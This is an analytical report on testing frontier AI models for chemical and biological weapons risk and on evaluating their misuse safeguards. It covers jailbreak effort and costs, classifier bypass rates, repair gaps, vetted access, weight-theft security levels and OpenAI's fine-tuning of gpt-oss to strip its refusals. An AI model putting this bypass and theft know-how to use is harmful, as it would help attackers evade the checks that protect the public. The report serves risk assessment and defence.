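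### Testing models with expert teams

Tests with novices now make less difference to some developers' decisions. In its *System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed its threshold for known weapons, "CB-1", but admits that it is hard to be sure. Anthropic already applies the corresponding safeguards, so a more precise answer would change little.

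The harder question is whether a model has reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Novices can't test whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. For Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic used several kinds of experts:

- Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, worked on scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack.
- Ten PhD chemists worked alone on novel chemical agents, seven with the model and three with only the internet.
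- Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an AI expert, spent 16 hours designing a defence against a crop disease.

The crop exercise was harmless but needed similar skills. Anthropic considered it the strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

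Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but there were only six pairs. If all were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck 1 time in 5 (3/6 × 2/5). Every pair also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The 72.5 days are the graders' estimate rather than the result of a comparison.

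In the chemical tests, Mythos 5's performance matched the user's own expertise, and it gave more help to people who were better at eliciting its abilities. It also made arithmetic mistakes and sometimes presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. Users could detect these errors only by redoing the calculations, which a chemist can do but a novice often can't. A test with novices would therefore have underestimated how much the model could help experts.

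The chemical trial also shows that labels for skill can be unclear. Anthropic describes the participants as PhD chemists in one place and seems to call them "non-expert" in another, presumably because they had no experience with weapons. A reader who saw only "non-expert" might imagine people much like those in the Boston laboratory.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It also thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

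Under the looser requirement about help in its February 2026 policy, Anthropic might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same findings.

### Can testers still rule out the threshold?

In February, Anthropic warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out the next threshold. Its doubts about Mythos 5 suggest that the warning was justified. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, argues that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

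Small trials can't rule out high success rates. If five expert teams tried a task with a model's help and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would fail about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). If 77 novices all failed, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 4%. Experts are scarce and expensive, so developers have the least data about the attackers who could do the most harm.

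Anthropic says it may skip the most demanding trials when a model does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change its assessment. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger, so it concluded that Opus 5, like Mythos 5, was below CB-2. Skipping trials saves effort, but a mistake in the Mythos 5 trials could carry over to the assessment of other models.

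Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reaches the same conclusion about CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model probably falls short, but criticised how Anthropic had reached its decision. They pointed out that the decision relied heavily on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had let outside testers study other risks.

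The reviewers' most specific criticism was about elicitation. In one automated test, Mythos 5.1 had to model and design RNA sequences, a task Anthropic had also given to human specialists. The specialists had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a specialised chip and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. The reviewers estimated that the specialists had received 2 to 10 times as many resources, and recommended that Anthropic increase the model's budget or show how its score changes with more tokens.

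This criticism is even stronger for a well-funded attacker. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars, and $1 million would pay for the test's $50 budget 20,000 times. More tokens might not improve the score, but a test with a $50 budget can't rule out that they would.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same system card, argues instead that the CB-2 tests rely on experts' opinions and have become "largely vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal tests. If so, larger budgets for the existing automated tests would not solve the problem, since a model that has passed a test can't show much improvement on it. Developers would need harder tests as well as more experts.

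### Fixing the attacker before the test

Small differences in participants' expertise, resources and working conditions can have large and unexpected effects on results, according to 2026 RAND research that Zhang summarises. These effects are more serious when people compare studies without a clear shared reference point. Testers should therefore state who took part, what they already knew and which resources they had.

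Zhang proposes fixing the attacker profile in advance. Each company would describe its assumed attackers in its safety policy, using all six attributes, then explain in each system card how the tests matched those descriptions. An independent body would check both documents and record the profiles in a public register before anyone knew the test results, leaving out dangerous details.

In the Boston laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues registered the design before participants started and the analysis plan before learning who had used AI. After the trial ended, they cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because the materials they had supplied made the original too hard to reach. They still didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

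A developer testing its own model for CB-2 would find this harder. The experts know they are using the model, and many of the results are their opinions of how much it helped. But the developer could decide in advance how many teams to test, how much to spend on tokens and what would count as replacing a specialist. It could also give independent graders the teams' plans without revealing which teams used the model.

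A fixed attacker profile could make testers overlook a danger they hadn't expected. If a company plans to test only expert teams, but its staff notice that the model is unusually good at guiding beginners through practical work, they should investigate. Hong and colleagues handled a similar problem by running extra analyses and labelling them as unplanned, so readers know to treat the estimate of 1.4 with more caution than the main result.

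Developers can also report results for more than one kind of attacker. Many automated tests could report success rates for 1, 5 and 100 attempts at little extra cost, and trials with people could include both novices and specialists. Readers could then look up the result for the attacker they are worried about, and a company that later changed which attacker it assumed would find it harder to hide how the change affected its results.

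## How strong must the safeguards on a deployed model be for a given attacker?

Getting past the safeguards must take more effort than the attacker can put in. A novice who needs months of advice may give up if every way past the safeguards stops working within days. An expert team with $3 million may need only one answer from the model, and can pay people to keep finding new ways past the safeguards.

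### Five layers of protection

Developers usually combine several safeguards, because each stops different people.

| Layer | How it works | Whom it mostly stops | Who can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests | People who simply ask | Anyone who copies a published jailbreak |
| Classifiers | Separate AI models check questions and answers and block dangerous ones | Novices and most people who copy old jailbreaks | Skilled, patient jailbreakers |
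| Account monitoring | The developer looks for misuse in past conversations and closes accounts | People who need many attempts or many weeks | People with a supply of new or stolen accounts |
| Identity checks | The developer gives risky abilities only to people it has vetted | Anonymous users and people it has banned | Insiders, and thieves using a vetted person's account |
| Quick repair | The developer retrains its classifiers when it learns of a jailbreak | People who rely on one jailbreak for months | People who keep a jailbreak secret or need it only briefly |

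Refusals are the weakest layer. In 2025, anyone could find public jailbreaks that defeated most models' refusals, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the most important of which are classifiers.

To build the classifiers, Anthropic listed forbidden uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but touch on weapons. It then had AI generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

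A persistent attacker could still get through with a success rate of 4.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have an 89% chance of at least one success, by the formula from the previous section. If the developer closed the account after five attempts, the chance would be only about 20%. Account monitoring can therefore make classifiers much more effective, provided the attacker can't easily open another account.

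### Why Anthropic concentrates on reliable jailbreaks

Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly for attackers with what it later called "relatively modest resources and expertise". It argues that making a biological weapon takes weeks or months, requires a lot of knowledge and skill, and often goes wrong, so someone with a basic technical education would have to ask a model dozens of questions over a long period.

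A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would help this attacker very little. They would need a universal jailbreak that didn't make the model's answers much worse. Anthropic concluded that it should make such jailbreaks rare and short-lived, but didn't have to stop every leak. For example, the classifiers often block requests for a nerve agent's chemical formula, but this isn't their purpose, because the formula is easy to find elsewhere.

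Anthropic's policy at the time required protection against "persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly, as a promise to block unlikely paths too or to stop every attempt.

The argument fails if one short conversation gives an attacker enough help. An attacker might get a detailed plan in one afternoon and spend the next six months following it without AI. Anthropic admits it can't be confident about this, but thinks someone with months to spend would gain far more from ongoing advice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two points, which a single conversation could resolve.

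Both could be right about different attackers. In the Boston laboratory trial, novices struggled for weeks with several kinds of task, and a plan from the first afternoon would not have corrected the mistakes they made later. An experienced microbiologist who lacks one piece of knowledge is much closer to the attacker thezvi describes.

### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic held a public challenge in which people tried to make a model protected by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and they averaged 50.

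In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a similar system. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

These hours don't translate directly into the effort a real attacker would need. Participants in the public challenge could submit answers to a grader, and needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to pass the sixth question. Real attackers have no grader, and novices are worse than experts at judging answers themselves, so the 50-hour figure probably understates a novice's effort more than an expert's. But Anthropic released smaller classifiers than the ones in the challenge and set them to block fewer harmless requests, and both changes could make the released classifiers easier to beat.

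Jailbreaks also tended to make the answers worse. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points for useful detail, compared with 7.0 for answers from an unprotected model. The gap probably overstates the effect, because participants moved on as soon as they had passed a question. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher.

A small trial gives more direct evidence. Anthropic asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a dangerous virus. A third had only the internet, a third had an unprotected model, and a third had a protected model plus a jailbreak made by an expert. The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, although Anthropic had given the jailbreak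 group an extra day because of technical problems.

With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns that others may degrade a model's answers less.

Anthropic pays people who report jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered $1,500 to $26,000, with the highest payments for jailbreaks that worked on every question. Someone who spent 50 hours earning the top payment would make $520 an hour. By February 2026 Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000, and more than 100 people were taking part each month. A criminal who wanted to buy a jailbreak would have to outbid Anthropic or find a seller who didn't want to deal with the company.

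### What happened after release

In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 1 day in every 5 to 10. Nine months later it said it hadn't learned of any public ones. People had reported some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent.

The repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. It had first said it could often fix a problem within 1 to 10 days, but it has not published how long the later repairs took. In 2025 Anthropic called it unlikely that attackers would find their own jailbreaks. In February 2026 it called this "plausible", though it still thought such jailbreaks were scarce and usually made the model less useful.

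Anthropic published another risk assessment in August 2026. According to thezvi, it suggests that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, the effort bounty hunters need to find a jailbreak may be a poor guide to what a skilled, well-funded team could achieve. Anthropic aims for its own testers to outperform everyone in its bounty programmes combined, but it ties this goal to the point where AI can automate most AI research, not to its threshold for novel weapons.

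The same assessment revealed that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with some of its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi adds that about 50,000 people were involved and that the classifiers did not run because a label marked their conversations as internal. Separately, a few contractors found a way to use Mythos Preview without restrictions. Anthropic checked the records of those conversations and considers the risk low.

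Neither group had to defeat a classifier, so testing how many hours a jailbreak takes would not have revealed either problem. The contractors' conversations were still unfiltered when Anthropic published its February assessment, which rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By thezvi's account, the August rating for biological risk was "low, but not negligible".

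Account monitoring has had mixed results. By February 2026 Anthropic was giving less priority to its slower, more thorough checks of past conversations because it had not found them useful enough. But it still investigates suspicious accounts, and Anthropic (2026) describes misuse the company discovered between December 2025 and August 2026. The people responsible ranged from politically motivated individuals to spyware sellers and state-sponsored groups, and someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to WDBO. These cases show that monitoring catches some capable attackers, but not what share.

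### What would six months of jailbreaks cost?

Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 200 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, and that an attacker needs a model's help for 180 days. These figures are invented. If the developer repairs each jailbreak after a fixed number of days, the attacker's cost is:

total cost = hours per jailbreak × hourly rate × (days of help needed ÷ days each jailbreak lasts)

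| Each jailbreak lasts | Jailbreaks needed | Total cost | Zhang's money tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 12 | $240,000 | Moderate ($50,000–$1 million) |
| 60 days | 3 | $60,000 | Moderate |
| 180 days | 1 | $20,000 | Low ($1,000–$50,000) |

Repairing jailbreaks quickly makes the project twelve times as expensive, at $240,000, without making any single jailbreak harder to find. That would stop an attacker with $30,000, who could afford one jailbreak but not twelve. It wouldn't stop Zhang's criminal group, whose budget is in the Moderate tier, or an operation at RAND's OC3, which can spend up to $1 million. An expert team with $3 million would spend only 8% of its budget.

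The radicalised microbiologist has less than $1,000 and couldn't buy even one. Someone with enough skill could do the work alone instead of paying, but they would spend 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to get about two weeks of access. Keeping up access for 180 days would take 2,400 hours, or more than 13 hours every day, which leaves little time for laboratory work.

The calculation assumes that every jailbreak costs the same. Later ones might be cheaper, because the attacker learns from the earlier ones, or more expensive, because fixing one jailbreak often blocks related ones. The assumed 200 hours per jailbreak is four times the average in Anthropic's challenge. At 50 hours each, twelve jailbreaks would cost $60,000.

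If someone publishes a jailbreak, the attacker's budget hardly matters. The person who found it has spent $20,000, but everyone else, including the microbiologist, can copy it for free. The copiers' access depends on how often people publish jailbreaks and how quickly the developer fixes them. If a jailbreak worked on 1 day in every 5 to 10, the rate Anthropic considered the upper limit in 2025, a copier would get between 18 and 36 days of help in six months. The gaps would badly disrupt a project that needed constant advice, but a patient attacker could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked.

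Publication also alerts the developer, so a public jailbreak is likely to stop working sooner than a secret one. The most useful jailbreak for an attacker would be one that a few people share privately for months, as long as none of them reports it to claim the bounty.

### Turning test results into an argument for safety

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make evidence about safeguards easier to judge. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan:

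1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence about how well they work.
4. Plan how to keep checking them after release.
5. Explain whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first step matters most for the choice of attacker. Without it, a developer could report that testers spent 3,000 hours on its model without showing whether that was enough. Anthropic's 2025 report follows roughly the same order, starting with the attacker and ending with how Anthropic will keep checking its assumptions.

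The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example of the final step, a safety case by Clymer and colleagues (2025). In the safety case, a hypothetical developer pays a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses this figure in a model of attacker behavior to estimate how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would do.

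Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people want to use a model for an attack. Sixty of them would give up before spending 50 hours trying to bypass the safeguards, 30 would spend between 50 and 200 hours, and 10 would spend more than 200. Each person has a 1% chance of success with the model's help and a 0.01% chance without it. The red team needs 50 hours to bypass the safeguards.

| Situation | People who get the model's help | Expected successful attacks |
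|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.01 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 1.00 |
| Safeguards, and attackers as skilled as the red team | 40 | 0.41 |
| Safeguards, and attackers who need four times as long | 10 | 0.11 |

The same test result supports two different estimates of risk, because the developer has to convert the red team's hours into the attacker's hours. A developer that assumes attackers are clumsy will conclude that its safeguards are almost four times as effective as it would if it assumed they were skilled. If all 100 attackers were expert teams willing to spend more than 200 hours, the safeguards wouldn't stop any of them.

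This method also lets the developer notice when safeguards are getting weaker. If bounty hunters who used to need 50 hours start succeeding in 10, the developer can recalculate the risk and respond before anyone misuses the model.

The weakest part is the estimate of how many people would give up. There are no survey data on how long would-be terrorists would keep trying, and Aum Shinrikyo continued for years despite repeated failures. Developers also describe jailbreaks differently. Anthropic pointed out in 2026 that there was still no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and proposed one. Until developers share a scale, a figure such as 50 hours may not be comparable between companies.

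### What changes when the attacker is an expert team?

Two of the assumptions behind ASL-3 fail for an expert team, because the team may not need sustained help and its questions can look like ordinary research. To stop such a team, a developer has to block a wider range of questions and worry more about single leaks. Anthropic's new classifiers in May 2025 covered only biological weapons and targeted a narrow range of information. The classifiers it applied to Mythos 5 in 2026 were far broader, and thezvi calls them "draconian".

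Classifiers already blocked a lot of ordinary science in 2025. Just before release, they blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, even though that test leaves out clearly hazardous information. In another experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks. This cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the share of harmless questions blocked on an advanced biology test from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks training on more examples of harmless biology could reverse the increase.

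An average across all users can hide a high rate of refusals in one field. The first generation of classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% but increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points. If 1% of harmless requests were about biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, the classifiers would block 38% of harmless biology requests, and users in other fields would see no extra refusals.

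### Vetted access

Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has reasonable security and has followed Anthropic's rules in the past before exempting its users from the classifiers. Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on if it sees signs of misuse.

In February 2026 Anthropic described one large life sciences company that could exempt up to 10,000 people. A few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to offer unfiltered models on the US government's secret networks to any authorised user with a security clearance, which millions of people have.

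Every exemption gives an attacker another possible way in. If 1 in 1,000 of those 10,000 employees misused their access or lost control of their account, ten people could use the model without its main safeguard. An outsider who stole an account would need some skill at hacking but none at jailbreaking. In November 2025 Anthropic began approving individuals at large organisations instead of exempting everyone there, which reduces the number of accounts worth stealing.

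Vetting is good at excluding novices, who rarely work for a laboratory that could vouch for them, but much worse at excluding expert insiders. It also favours scientists at big, established institutions, because a student or a researcher at a small laboratory abroad may have an equally good reason to request access but find it harder to prove.

### Two standards for novel weapons

Anthropic's policy distinguishes what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. The two are similar for known weapons (CB-1) but differ widely for novel weapons (CB-2).

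| | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3; expects to meet the industry standard | Individuals and small teams should not be able to jailbreak models reliably |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more topics; advise governments on detection | Even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak models reliably |

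For CB-2, Anthropic promises to make its safeguards wider but not necessarily stronger. In the cost example, wider safeguards would force an expert team to use jailbreaks for more of its questions, but each jailbreak would still cost $20,000. Suppose the team would spend up to $1.5 million, half of its budget, on jailbreaks. To make the team use up that money within 180 days, the developer would have to raise the effort per jailbreak from 200 hours to 1,250, or cut the repair time from 15 days to about two and a half.

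This is less than Anthropic once expected to do. In May 2025 Anthropic said that a model that reached its threshold for helping state weapons programmes would probably require a new and stricter standard, ASL-4, which it had not yet written. It has since replaced both the threshold and the plan.

Anthropic says it can't commit to the higher standard alone, because the overall risk depends on every developer. This is partly right, since an attacker will choose whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. Extra safeguards on one model therefore achieve little if a rival's model is just as useful and has weaker ones. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer whose model has an ability that no other model has. An expert team that needed that ability would have to get past that developer's safeguards, however weak everyone else's were.

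OpenAI relied on identity checks when it released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted users. Blocking by topic would work poorly because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in a company's software, but differ in who they are and what they will do with the answer.

A small group is easier to watch than 10,000 exempt employees, and an unknown criminal is unlikely to be admitted. A state's hackers could still break into a vetted company and use its account, as the intruders in Mandiant's cases used their victims' AI models. Restricted access also leaves out many defenders, such as hospitals and small software firms. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, attackers may have similar abilities before OpenAI gives these defenders access.

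## How do attacker assumptions change the protection of model weights?

The safeguards on a hosted model work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run it elsewhere, without classifiers, account monitoring or identity checks, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Google DeepMind (2025) gives this loss of most safeguards as a reason to protect weights especially carefully. The developer also can't take back a copy, so it can't fix a leak the way it can repair a jailbreak.

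Theft also saves the attacker the cost of training a model, which RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens that the AI Security Institute allows for its 32-step attack would cost at most $500. Newer models may cost more to run, but many attackers who could never train a frontier model could afford to use a stolen one.

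### From attacker to security level

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should withstand, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). To decide which measures belong at each level, its researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and, with experts' help, rated how feasible each was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A measure against one of these methods generally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that method.

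| Level | Attacker to withstand | Examples of added measures | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial cloud security, multifactor login, basic staff training | Little, since it relies on existing products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests | Applying the industry's best practice everywhere |
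| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence | A well-funded testing team; fewer staff with access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving it, integrity tests for staff, four layers | Much more lost productivity; perhaps redesigned data centres |
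| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers | Not achievable in 2024; would probably need government help |

Eight of the 38 attack methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that expects nothing worse than a crime syndicate or an insider can leave out the defences against those eight, but it will be exposed to all of them if its attacker is more capable than it assumed.

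RAND describes the costs mostly as effort and lost productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimates that its ASL-3 security standard, aimed mainly at non-state thieves, would take about 5–10% of employees. In a company of 2,000 people, that is 100 to 200 staff. At the Google salary of $500,000 used earlier, they would cost $50–100 million a year, at least 50 times the largest budget of an OC3 operation. The defender has to stop many attackers using many methods, any one of which could be enough to steal the weights.

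The attacker's patience matters as well as their budget. Frontier models can take up terabytes of storage, so a limit on how much data can leave each day slows a thief down:

days needed = size of the weights ÷ daily limit

If a model's weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and a limit on outgoing data let an attacker copy 4 gigabytes a day (both figures are invented), copying the weights would take 500 days. That is longer than the year RAND assumes for an OC4 operation, but an OC5 operation can last for years. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

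### Can the people who would misuse a model steal it?

Google DeepMind argues (see the first section) that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be good at stealing model weights. If so, a developer could protect a model with dangerous biological knowledge against OC2 attackers and worry less about OC3 attackers.

The argument fits the radicalised microbiologist, who has almost no chance of breaking into an AI company. But the microbiologist could get the weights from someone else. To use invented figures, suppose the microbiologist has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing a model this year, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that someone else steals and publishes it. The second route is then 500 times as likely as the first, and a developer that considered only the microbiologist's hacking skills would miss nearly all of the risk.

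RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so whoever leaked them didn't need to be a skilled hacker.

A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, and a criminal group would earn more by selling it to a few buyers than by giving it away. An employee with a political motive, or someone who thinks AI should be free to all, seems more likely to post the weights online. Google DeepMind's argument is therefore stronger against states and criminals than against leakers, though even a private sale could give the model to a group that couldn't have stolen it.

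Google DeepMind's definition of misuse allows for this. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers harm done with stolen models as well as deployed ones, and does not require the user to be the thief. The company also raised its security target in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, the target for misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Those are the attackers in OC3, so the target now covers some of the thieves that the company's earlier argument treated as a minor concern.

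### Does theft by a few insiders matter?

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It did not design it to stop states that specifically target the company or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make these excluded attackers much more dangerous.

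In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers the standard must protect against, meaning people who have continuous access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Previously, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Despite its similar name, RAND's SL3 has to withstand insiders, including the employees best placed to steal a model.

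The exclusion meant that Anthropic did not have to show that its controls would stop those employees, but it did not exempt them from the controls. Anthropic had already planned to require several people's approval for access to the weights, make that access temporary, and plant fake weights to catch thieves.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, which also appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For known weapons, it worried mainly that many people would get a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely to cause this than theft, and believed few employees were capable of theft.

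| Event | Chance in a year | People who get help | Days of help each | Expected days of help in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a jailbreak | 50% | 100 | 15 | 750 |
| An insider steals the model and keeps it | 1% | 1 | 270 | 2.7 |
| An insider steals the model and publishes it | 1% | 100 | 270 | 270 |

The 270 days reflect an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Zhang, that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. After about nine months, people could download an equally capable model anyway.

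If the insider keeps the model, the jailbreak matters almost 300 times as much as the theft, and Anthropic is right. If the insider publishes it, the theft matters as much as the jailbreak once the chance of theft reaches about 3%. Three hundred employees, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a year, would bring the chance to that level. This is one reason to limit how many people can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which would reduce the chance to a few in a thousand at the same rate per person. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

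Counting users also ignores how dangerous each one is. With the invented figures from the earlier comparison of novices and expert teams, giving the model to 100 novices who each make one attempt would add 9,900 expected deaths, while selling it to one expert team that makes one attempt would add 100,000. The insider exclusion is therefore easier to justify for a model that helps mainly with known weapons, where experts may gain little, than for one that helps expert teams create new ones.

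### Why novel weapons point to SL4

For known weapons (CB-1), Anthropic recommends that the whole industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft", a standard that resembles RAND's description of SL2. For novel weapons (CB-2), it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", so that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to cause catastrophe with stolen or modified weights.

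The budget of Anthropic's example team partly explains the choice of SL4, but the stronger argument is that a state could steal the model for its own weapons programme or pass it to a team it supports. The example team has millions of dollars, while an OC3 operation has at most $1 million, so SL3 would be too weak if the team spent its money on theft. But a few biologists with $3 million couldn't mount an OC4 operation, which involves 100 specialists and a state's resources.

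Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself when a model crosses CB-2. Its minimum is still ASL-3, which doesn't cover attacks by states that target the company or by employees with access to the weights.

The original reason for leaving out those states also weakens as models improve. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that its model would add little to what a state could already do. By 2026 it thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons. If a model substantially helps the people a state employs, the state has a reason to steal it.

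A company has to start building stronger security before a model crosses the threshold, because the work takes time. RAND warns that some SL5 measures may take years. By April 2026 Anthropic had started several "moonshot" research projects on security. It intends them to lead to unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. It ties their completion to the point where AI can automate most AI research, not to CB-2.

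Outsiders can't easily tell how secure any of these companies is. "Security Level 2+" and ASL-3 are standards that the companies set for themselves, and both seem to fall between SL2 and SL4. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for independent testing and audits, but did not require it to share the audit findings with anyone except its management. According to the commentary on Google DeepMind's framework, that framework also relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves, but an auditor could publish the level a company had reached without describing those defences.

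### OpenAI's test of an open-weight model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, security levels SL1 to SL5 no longer matter for that model, because anyone can get the weights without stealing them. The developer therefore has to consider before release what attackers could turn the model into.

OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Earlier developers of open-weight models had often tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, but this was weak evidence of how an altered version would behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as the attacker and retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to make it as dangerous as they could.

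"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. This is a sensible upper limit, because someone who could build such a model would gain much less from the release of gpt-oss.

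The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology and another on hacking challenges, using OpenAI's own methods, which are probably better than most attackers could manage.

| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of retraining | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or no gain |
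| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's tests; similar on average in tests by SecureBio | Worse on every test |
| Main weakness | Worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Couldn't complete any simulated network attack without hints |

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. The model could therefore be nearly useless to one attacker even if it helped another with the same budget.

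OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study is stronger evidence about added risk than about absolute risk. The researchers retrained only gpt-oss and not its rivals, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But they had fairly little training data and used simple tools, so a patient attacker might have got more out of the model. The margin for error in biology was also small. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but in July 2025 it began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

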